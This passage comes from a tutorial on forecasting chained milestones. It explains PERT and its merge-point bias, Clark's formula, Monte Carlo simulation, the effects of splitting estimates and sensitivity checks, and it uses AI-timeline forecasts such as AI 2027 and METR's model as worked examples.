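Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If finishing any one branch is enough, the milestone's date is the earliest finish date among the branches. The table shows three independent example stages in each arrangement.

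| Arrangement of the three stages | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 3.6 years | 7.4 years | 15 years |
| In parallel, all needed | 1.9 years | 4.0 years | 9.5 years |
| In parallel, any one is enough | 5 months | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |

Each of the three stages has a median duration of 2 years, but the chance that all three finish within 2 years is 12.5%. Running them in parallel reduces the median total time from 7.4 years to 4.0, a little over half the sequential time rather than a third of it.

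### How much later the merge point is

If two independent branches have the same normal distribution of finish times, the milestone where they merge is expected 0.56 standard deviations later than either branch's mean. With four branches it is 1.03 standard deviations later, and with ten it is 1.54. This happens because one late branch delays the milestone even if the others finish early.

Positive correlation reduces the expected delay, because branches that run late together delay the project only once. For two branches whose durations have the same normal distribution and correlation ρ, the expected delay is √((1 − ρ)/π) standard deviations.

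| Correlation between branches | Chance that both meet a 50% date | Chance that all four meet a 50% date | Expected delay with two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6% | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 0.40 standard deviations |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | none |

In a sequence of tasks, positive correlation between durations does not change the mean finish time but makes very late finishes more likely. At a merge point, it makes the mean finish earlier. A planner who assumes independence throughout a large project therefore overstates the delay at merge points and understates the spread along each path, so neither high nor low correlation is the cautious assumption everywhere. Correlation also reduces the benefit of having alternative routes, where only the first to finish counts. With two equal, independent routes, the first finishes on average 0.56 standard deviations earlier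 than a single route would, and this gain disappears as ρ approaches 1.

### How PERT works

The best-known method for scheduling networks of tasks comes from the US Navy's Polaris missile programme. A team from the Navy, Lockheed and the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton began work on PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) in January 1958, and *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* presented it to other researchers in 1959. The details are in the U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958). The method has five steps:

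1. Draw the project as a network of events, joined by the activities that lead from one to the next.
2. Ask the engineers responsible for each activity for an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b. The pessimistic time is one that perhaps one activity in a hundred would need, leaving aside "acts of God" such as wrecks and unusual strikes.
3. Calculate each activity's mean with the classic project-planning formula, (a + 4m + b)/6, and its standard deviation as (b − a)/6.
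4. Find the path with the largest total of means. This is the critical path, and its total is the expected finish.
5. Add the variances along that path and use a normal curve to find the chance of meeting any scheduled date.

In the report's illustrative network, the final event is expected in week 92, with a standard deviation of about 6 weeks. It is scheduled for week 82, and under PERT the chance of meeting that date is 5%.

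### The missing merge points

Step 4 ignores every path except the longest. The PERT team knew this made the expected dates too early. In their report's example, two parallel activities each have an expected duration of 12 months and a standard deviation of one month. The expected time to finish both is about 12½ months, but PERT gives 12. The team guessed that the bias for the whole missile programme might be a couple of months. They accepted it because the exact calculation was too demanding for the computers they hoped to use, and because managers could see from a single critical path where a delay would matter.

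The size of the error depends on how close the other paths are in length to the critical path. In the illustrative network, a second path reaches the final event in week 84, 8 weeks before the critical path. If the two paths are independent, including the second delays the expected finish by less than a week and lowers the chance of finishing by week 92 from 50% to 46%. If both paths had an expected finish of week 92, the delay would be more than 3 weeks.

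Better methods soon followed. *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gave formulas for the larger of two normal variables with any means, standard deviations and correlation, and approximations for more than two. *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (Fulkerson, 1962) described a method that works through the network one event at a time, averaging over the possible durations of the jobs that end at each event but treating their starting times as fixed. Like PERT's estimate, the result is never later than the true mean, but it is usually much closer to it and never further away.

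Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, proves that PERT's estimate of the expected finish is never too late if the activities' mean durations are right. In any run of the project, the finish is at least as late as the end of every path, so the expected finish is at least as late as the expected end of every path, including the one PERT picks. PERT's estimate equals the expected finish only if one path is certain to be the longest. In his example, each job takes between 0 and 2 units of time, with all durations equally likely. PERT's estimate for any number of these jobs in parallel is 1 unit. With eight jobs, the true mean is 1.78 units, and the chance of finishing within 1 unit is one in 256.

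### The three estimates

PERT's formula for the mean assumes that each activity's time follows a beta distribution. PERT's developers chose this distribution by intuition because they had no data on activity times. Calculating the exact mean requires solving a cubic equation, so they used a linear approximation instead. The approximation is close unless the most likely time is near one end of the range. If the most likely time equals the optimistic time, the exact mean is 21% of the way from the optimistic time to the pessimistic time, while the formula gives 17%.

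The formula for the standard deviation doesn't match the question the engineers answer. If a and b are the 1st and 99th percentiles of a normal distribution, they are 4.65 standard deviations apart, so dividing the difference by 6 gives a figure 22% too low. For the example stage, the optimistic, most likely and pessimistic estimates are about 3 months, 11½ months and 14.7 years. From these, PERT calculates a mean of 3.1 years and a standard deviation of 2.4 years, compared with true values of 2.9 and 3.0. The mean is reasonable only because the inputs are exact, and few people can estimate a 99th percentile accurately.

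MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964) distinguished errors caused by the beta distribution, by the two formulas and by imprecise estimates. Sullivan and Hayya's *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978) reports that the 1964 study found errors could reach 33% for the expected time and 17% for the standard deviation, but would usually be below 5% or 10%. It also mentions an example by Hartley and Wortham in which PERT's expected finish was 172% too early. An estimate of a duration cannot be more than 100% below the true value, so the 172% must be a percentage of PERT's own figure, which would make the true mean 2.7 times what PERT gave.

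Trietsch and Baker criticize the beta distribution more strongly. They calculate that it works well only if an activity's standard deviation is at most 0.66 times its mean, and 80% of the field data they examined exceeded that limit. The typical ratio was about 1, as it is for the example stage. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, like Keefer and Bodily's comparison, found that other three-point rules estimate both the mean and the variance of beta distributions far more accurately than PERT's formulas do.

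### A small network, by hand and by simulation

Suppose a team writes a specification, builds the hardware and the software in parallel, and then tests them together. All times are in months.

| Task | a | m | b | PERT mean | PERT standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Hardware | 4 | 9 | 20 | 10 | 2.67 |
| Software | 3 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 2.67 |
| Joint testing | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

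The critical path runs through the hardware, so PERT's expected finish is 4 + 10 + 3 = 17 months. The variances add up to 8, which makes the standard deviation 2.8 months.

Clark's formula adds the merge point. For two normal branches with means μ₁ and μ₂, first calculate

s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) and k = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s

The expected time of the later one is then μ₁Φ(k) + μ₂Φ(−k) + sφ(k), where Φ and φ are the standard normal CDF and density. If the hardware and software times are independent, s is 3.77 and k is 0.265. The expected time until both are ready is 10 × 0.605 + 9 × 0.395 + 3.77 × 0.385, or 11.06 months, and the expected time for the whole project is 18.06 months. If the two times have a correlation of 0.5, the merge adds 0.64 months instead of 1.06.

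A simulation needs no formula for the maximum. Each run draws the four durations, using `=NORM.INV(RAND(),10,2.67)` for the hardware and similar formulas for the others. It then adds the specification time, the longer of the hardware and software times, and the testing time. With enough runs, the results approach the values in the second row.

| Method | Mean | Chance of finishing within 17 months | 90th percentile |
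|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 17.0 months | 50% | 20.6 months |
| Simulation with the merge point | 18.1 months | 34% | 21.2 months |

PERT's error is smaller at the 90th percentile than at the mean. The later of two normal branches varies less than either branch alone, so PERT overstates the spread here, which partly offsets its mean being too early.

Normal draws keep the comparison with PERT simple. In a real forecast, each task should have its own skewed distribution, and the simulation can draw from those without any other change. Exact calculation is rarely practical for large networks. Möhring describes a proof by Hagstrom that finding the exact chance of finishing by a given date belongs to a class of problems that very probably have no efficient method.

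### A critical path that changes between runs

In the simulation, the hardware takes longer in about 60% of runs and the software in the other 40%. Sullivan and Hayya call the share of runs in which a task is on the longest path its criticality index. PERT would show the hardware as critical and the software as having a month to spare.

This affects how managers spend money. PERT's arithmetic implies that shortening the hardware work by a month brings the finish forward by a month, and that shortening the software work achieves nothing. The true expected gains are 0.55 months for the hardware and 0.35 months for the software. Hartley and Wortham's *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966) lists optimistic finish dates and misidentified critical paths as the known consequences of PERT's approximations. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* simulated simple textbook networks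 and found errors large enough to raise serious questions about whether PERT's duration estimates are useful.

GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) warns managers that the critical path changes as activities slip or finish early, and tells them to also watch paths that are nearly critical. These might be paths with less than 5 days to spare in a short project, or with 2 or 3 months to spare in a programme that takes years.

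Scheduling software can also label the wrong path critical. In one of GAO's examples, the longest path to a house-building milestone takes 13 working days, and the path through the heating and ventilation work can slip by 2 days without delaying the milestone. If the contractor enters a fixed date for the heating inspection, the software wrongly marks that second path as critical too. A simulation avoids this error only if the modeller first removes such artificial dates.

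### Official guidance and evidence of calibration

Magasic's *Schedule Risk at Early Acquisition* (2024) notes that a schedule risk analysis is one of the ten best practices in GAO's schedule guide. Leotta's *GAO Agile Assessment Guide* (2024) still lists the December 2015 edition as GAO's guide to schedules. The 2012 draft, GAO's *Schedule Assessment*, has sections on three-point durations, named risks, correlation, spare time for delays, and branches the project follows only with some probability.

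NASA (2012) defines the joint confidence level as the probability that a project both costs no more than its target and finishes by its target date. Because the project must meet both targets, a 70% joint level would require an 84% chance of meeting each one if cost and schedule were independent, but only 70% if they always overran together.

NASA's inspector general (NASA OIG) dates the formal requirement to 2009, after a long history of overruns. *NID 7120.122*, a directive amending revision E of NASA's project rules, requires divisions to plan and budget projects at a 70% joint level unless the deciding official approves another, and to justify any budget below 70%. NASA (2024) issued revision F as an interim directive that expires in December 2025, so anyone citing 70% as a current requirement should check the rules now in force.

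There is little evidence that these methods produce better-calibrated schedules, in which projects meet their 90% dates closer to 90% of the time. Trietsch and Baker found no sign that anyone had successfully validated PERT's calculations on field data, although the 1958 team had planned to compare estimates with actual times and adjust the formula.

Their own test used the family of nine projects in which PERT's 90% dates would have failed eight times. They set new dates for each project using the ratios of actual to estimated times in the other projects, and eight of the nine would have met the new dates. All nine came from one organisation and one project manager, which makes past ratios unusually informative. The test also compared total activity times, as if each project were a single sequence, so it supports correcting estimates with past results but does not test how to handle merge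 points. Most of PERT's failures there came from optimistic estimates, which simulating the network would not have corrected.

### A milestone that needs chips, data and an algorithm

Suppose a new technology needs cheap enough chips, enough data and a better algorithm, and a forecaster estimates that their chances of being ready by a certain year are 80%, 70% and 40%. If the three are independent, the chance that all will be ready is 22%. A forecaster who considers only the least likely requirement would say 40%. That is the highest the joint chance can be, and it requires the chips and data to be ready in every case where the algorithm is.

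The true figure may well lie in between, because a promising algorithm would attract money for chips and data. If, once the algorithm exists, the chance for chips rises to 90% and the chance for data rises to 85%, and the two are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 31%.

The forecaster also has to check that the three efforts can run in parallel. If each takes as long as an example stage and all can start today, the median for the milestone is 4.0 years. If nobody knows which data to collect until the algorithm exists, data collection has to wait for the algorithm while work on the chips goes on in parallel, and the median is about 5.3 years.

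## Checking and reporting a chained forecast

A simulation accepts whatever inputs the forecaster supplies, so a mislabelled percentile or a stage counted twice still produces a smooth curve and a plausible date. Comparing the result with other forecasts, and later with what actually happened, catches many of these mistakes.

### Comparing the chain with a direct forecast

The simplest check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the chain's result to forecast the final event's date directly. In the running example, the chain's median is 7.4 years. A direct median of 6 years would suggest that this person had added the three medians in their head, while 20 years would suggest that they expect an obstacle the chain leaves out. Either forecast could be the better one, but a large gap between them needs an explanation.

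Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, once seemed to contradict each other. The median date was April 2026 for "weakly general" AI, which had to pass tests such as a school mathematics exam, and January 2031 for general AI, which had to pass harder ones such as assembling a model car. Those dates are about 57 months apart. Another question asked how many months would separate weakly general AI from superintelligent AI, and its median was about 26. (The forecasts are old, and only their arithmetic matters here.)

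Some of the discrepancy may be harmless, because the difference between two median dates generally doesn't equal the median gap between them. Suppose the median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 years away, with an 80% interval from 10 months to 11 years, and the gap after it had a median of 26 months, with an 80% interval from 5 months to 11 years. If both are lognormal and independent, the two median dates are about 42 months apart, which is about 16 months more than the median gap. Perfectly consistent forecasts could therefore produce about half of the 31-month discrepancy, and more if the gap were more uncertain.

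Differences in definitions may explain some of the rest. If the gap question used a stricter definition of weakly general AI, the gap it measured started later and was shorter. But the question also mentioned superintelligence, a harder end point that should make the gap longer. The questions may also have attracted different forecasters, some of whom may have forgotten to update old answers.

To separate these explanations, one group could answer all three questions in one sitting, with identical definitions. If a person is sure that both milestones will arrive, their mean gap should equal the difference between their two mean dates. If it doesn't, their answers are inconsistent.

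A second model can also serve as a check. The AI evaluation group METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33, and found that the larger model's conclusions held up fairly well. But METR took much of its structure from the larger model, so both could contain the same mistakes.

The same caution applies to the AI Futures Project's update for the second quarter of 2026. It forecast the automation of coding from three trends: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup AI gives software engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were similar, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, but all three trends feed into one model, and the same people chose the parameters. They acknowledge that they may have favored their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified speedup model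 before setting his own speedup parameters.

### Splitting a stage on paper

Dividing a stage into smaller parts adds no information about how long the stage will take, so it shouldn't change the forecast for the whole stage, but in many simulations it does.

Suppose the forecaster divides one example stage into four equal parts. Each part's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are a quarter of the original values, at 2, 6 and 18 months. If the simulation draws the four parts independently, the stage's mean stays at 2.9 years but its standard deviation falls from 3.0 years to 1.5. With n equal parts, each has a variance of s²/n², where s is the original standard deviation. The variances add up to s²/n, so the stage's standard deviation becomes s/√n.

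| Number of parts | Median and 80% interval, independent parts | Median and 80% interval, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years (0.7 to 6.0) | 2.0 years (0.7 to 6.0) |
| 4 | 2.6 years (1.4 to 4.8) | 2.3 years (0.9 to 5.5) |
| 16 | 2.8 years (2.0 to 3.9) | 2.4 years (1.1 to 5.3) |

A forecaster who began with a range from 8 months to 6 years would end up 80% sure of finishing between 2.0 and 3.9 years, just by splitting the stage into four parts and treating them as independent. Including a correlation between the parts prevents most of this false precision. If the parts really are independent, each needs twice the relative spread of the whole stage. A narrower forecast is justified only if the forecaster knows more about the parts, such as how long similar ones took before.

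The test also works for chances of success. If a forecaster divides a step with an 80% chance into two and gives each half 80%, the combined chance falls to 64%. Each half should have been given about 89%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the three-stage chain with independent lognormal durations, where each stage has a 10% chance of never finishing. Each later row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

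| Assumption changed | Median | Chance of finishing within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 years | 51% |
| Durations have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 | 9.5 years | 52% |
| Durations follow a Weibull distribution | 9.5 years | 52% |
| Stage two takes twice as long at every percentile | 12.9 years | 38% |
| All failures have the same cause | 8.0 years | 63% |
| No stage can fail | 7.4 years | 70% |

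For someone who needs the median, more work on the distribution family or the correlation would be wasted. Finding out whether the stages could fail for the same reason would be much more useful. The family and the correlation matter more for estimating very late completion.

In a large model, a single input can dominate the result. One parameter of the AI Futures Model sets how much harder or easier each doubling of AI's time horizon is than the one before. METR reports that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo tried a related change in December 2025, when he replaced his accelerating trend with a steady exponential one. According to AI Futures, this delayed his forecast date by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030.

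Kokotajlo was unsure whether he should have kept the other inputs fixed. Someone who thinks the trend is steady probably also has a different view of what a time horizon measures, and so of how long a horizon AI needs before it can automate coding. If two inputs are linked, changing only one can produce a combination of assumptions that nobody holds.

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss their combined effect. In METR's simpler model, strong diminishing returns to software research give a date of about 2034. Slow automation pushes the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in AI efficiency. METR concludes that a date after 2036 would need both. A forecaster should therefore also run the model with the two or three most influential inputs all set to their pessimistic values.

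### Comparing early milestones with events

Forecasters can check a chained forecast against its early milestones years before the final event. If the first example stage takes 5 years, its duration is at the 86th percentile of its distribution. That result alone does not refute the forecast, which gave a 14% chance of the stage taking at least that long. But if the stages are correlated, the forecast for the remaining stages should change. With a ρ of 0.5, the median for each of the other two stages rises from 2 years to about 3.2.

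The AI 2027 forecasters have compared their scenario with events several times. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In its second-quarter update, it estimated roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. At 75%, a year of real events covers nine months of the scenario.

According to the update, coding would be automated in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this point about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 20 months by the pace gives February 2027 at 90% and late summer 2027 at 70%, so the choice of measures alone moves the date by about half a year.

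The rise from 65% to 70–90% does not show that AI progress accelerated by that much, because the group also changed its method. It dropped older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began to estimate the research speedup inside AI companies separately from the speedup available to the public. The speedup measure looked slow partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

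Some predictions can't be placed on a scale of pace. The scenario predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters think this has not happened. They also think security at leading AI companies is worse than the scenario assumed. The scenario predicted that Chinese models would lag by about six months, which is close to the seven months that one analysis found.

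This comparison mainly tests whether AI's coding ability, and the trends behind it, are developing at the expected speed. It provides little evidence about the later stages, in which AI was supposed to speed up research 25-fold and then 250-fold. Assuming a constant pace is especially doubtful there, because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. One scenario also can't show whether the forecasters' intervals were wide enough, because that would take many forecasts with known outcomes. METR thinks it probably can't test its model on data from before 2026, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

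### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A forecast built from a chain can produce at least three "central" dates. In the running example, without failures or correlation, they are all different:

| Output | Value |
|---|---|
| Most likely total duration | about 5½ years |
| One run with every input at its median | 6 years |
| Median of all the simulated runs | 7.4 years |

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, criticizes several news outlets for mixing these up. The scenario was named for a year that the forecasters considered among the most likely. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, that his median had moved later by publication, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely year. News reports compared 2027 with a run of the new model at median inputs,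 or with Kokotajlo's new median. Some also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "rather than in 2027".

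A comparison like this can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. In December 2025, Lifland's own 10th percentile for the automation of coding was mid-2027 and his median was mid-2032. A lognormal distribution that matches both, measured from the end of 2025, peaks in autumn 2027, so the same forecast can have 2027 as its most likely year and 2032 as its median.

Comparisons of the same statistic show that the forecasts had moved later. The first row comes from AI Futures and the others from the group's January account.

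| Quantity | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, model run with Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 | December 2031 |
| Artificial general intelligence, Lifland's own median | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Artificial general intelligence, Kokotajlo's own median | 2028 | December 2030 |

The size of the shift depends on whose forecast is meant. It was between two and three years for Kokotajlo, about four for Lifland and five for the model. The model's figure would be just over three years if the old model had used a steady exponential trend, which gave September 2028. The reports were right about the direction, and the forecasters admit that they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year prominently. (Both men have since moved their dates earlier again.)

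A scenario written by always choosing the most likely next step will be unrealistically uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. An author using this method would never include it, yet over three years it has a 67% chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more surprises, though each one would have given critics an unlikely detail to attack.

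### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

In their almanac experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting an estimate helped with very large, unfamiliar quantities and often hurt with ordinary ones. They found the same pattern when they reanalyzed two earlier studies, in which splitting reduced the error for all nine problems with extreme, uncertain answers but made no overall difference for the other six.

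The spread of people's answers helps explain when splitting an estimate fails. For immigration from Argentina, the upper quartile of the direct guesses was 10 times the lower quartile. Guesses at each component were just as spread out, and multiplying them widened the ratio to about 140. For the area of the United States, splitting reduced the ratio from 200 to about 2. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend measuring this disagreement before deciding whether to split. A forecaster can do this by asking several people about one stage and about the whole chain. If they disagree as much about the stage as about the chain, splitting is unlikely to help.

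Software estimation is closer to a chained forecast because its parts are added instead of multiplied. Jørgensen, in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, had seven teams at a consultancy estimate the effort for two finished or nearly finished projects that they knew nothing about. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up its activities.

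| Project | Actual effort | Average error, estimated as a whole | Average error, estimated by activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,340 hours | 45% | 23% |
| B | 766 hours | 55% | 31% |

Each average covers only three or four teams, and the teams had 90 minutes to estimate by activity but only 60 to estimate the whole. Jørgensen calls the study exploratory. From the teams' recorded discussions, he concludes that estimating the whole worked only when someone remembered a very similar project, and he recommends that companies without one estimate by activity. Of two earlier studies, one found that estimates by activity were more over-optimistic, and the other found an improvement in one experiment but not in a second.

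Splitting did not reduce the teams' overconfidence. With either method, they were on average 86% sure that the actual effort would fall between their minimum and maximum, but it did so only 43% of the time.

Splitting can also improve statistical forecasts under similar conditions. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 annual series, such as airline accidents and computer sales, into parts driven by different causes. The typical error fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for splitting, and it hardly changed for the other three.

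Splitting can also change a probability without adding any knowledge. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge an event by its description, and that a more detailed description tends to make the event seem more likely. For example, someone might give a 30% chance that a stage runs late. Asked separately for the chance of a delay caused mainly by funding, by staff, by equipment and by anything else, the same person might give answers that add up to 50%. This effect, which psychologists call unpacking, can inflate the estimated chance of failure in a chain that lists many ways to fail, so a forecaster should ask for the total as well as the parts.

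Recent work with AI forecasters also splits questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to break a question into independent or nearly independent factual parts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five sub-questions, and other agents forecast them without knowing the main question. The final forecast uses their answers and the original question.

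Hiding the main question from the agents prevents them from adjusting their answers to reach a total they already believe. Each sub-question must then state its own conditions, because an agent asked for the chance that a drug passes Phase III will not otherwise know to assume that it passed Phase II. Such a system makes its final forecast with a fresh judgement instead of multiplying the parts, so its accuracy does not show whether multiplication would have worked.

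These experiments and tests covered quantities, hours of work, yearly statistics and separate questions. None scored a forecast built from a chain of research milestones against the actual date of the last one.

### A template for reporting the result

Adamczewski recommends never reducing a timeline forecast to the year by which the chance reaches 50%. A usable report also needs to include the assumptions that would change the answer if they were different. The table shows a completed template for the running example, with a 10% chance of failure in each stage.

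| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and starting point | All three stages finished, counted from today |
| Conditions | Funding continues and nobody deliberately pauses the work |
| Inputs for each stage | 10th percentile 8 months, median 2 years, 90th percentile 6 years |
| Quantiles, counting runs that never finish | 10% by 4 years, 50% by 9.7 years, 70% by about 20 years |
| Chance of never | 27% if the stages fail for separate reasons, 10% if they all share one cause |
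| Correlation assumed | None. With a ρ of 0.5, the three times become 3.1, 9.5 and 23 years |
| Families tried | Lognormal. The 70% point is about 17 years with a Weibull and 23 with a log-logistic |
| Direct forecast | Median of 8 years, from a colleague who had not seen the chain |
| Adjustments by judgement | None |

Even experienced forecasters can easily leave out the conditions. Until mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects a slowdown would need to add the delay to those dates.

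Forecasters who adjust a model's output should publish both versions, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from the forecaster's judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's simulated median for the automation of coding was late 2030, and his own was mid-2032. He chose a later date mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

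A report on a group's forecast should separate the uncertainty in the combined curve from the disagreement between members. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. An average would hide that a quarter of the experts put it at 1% or less.
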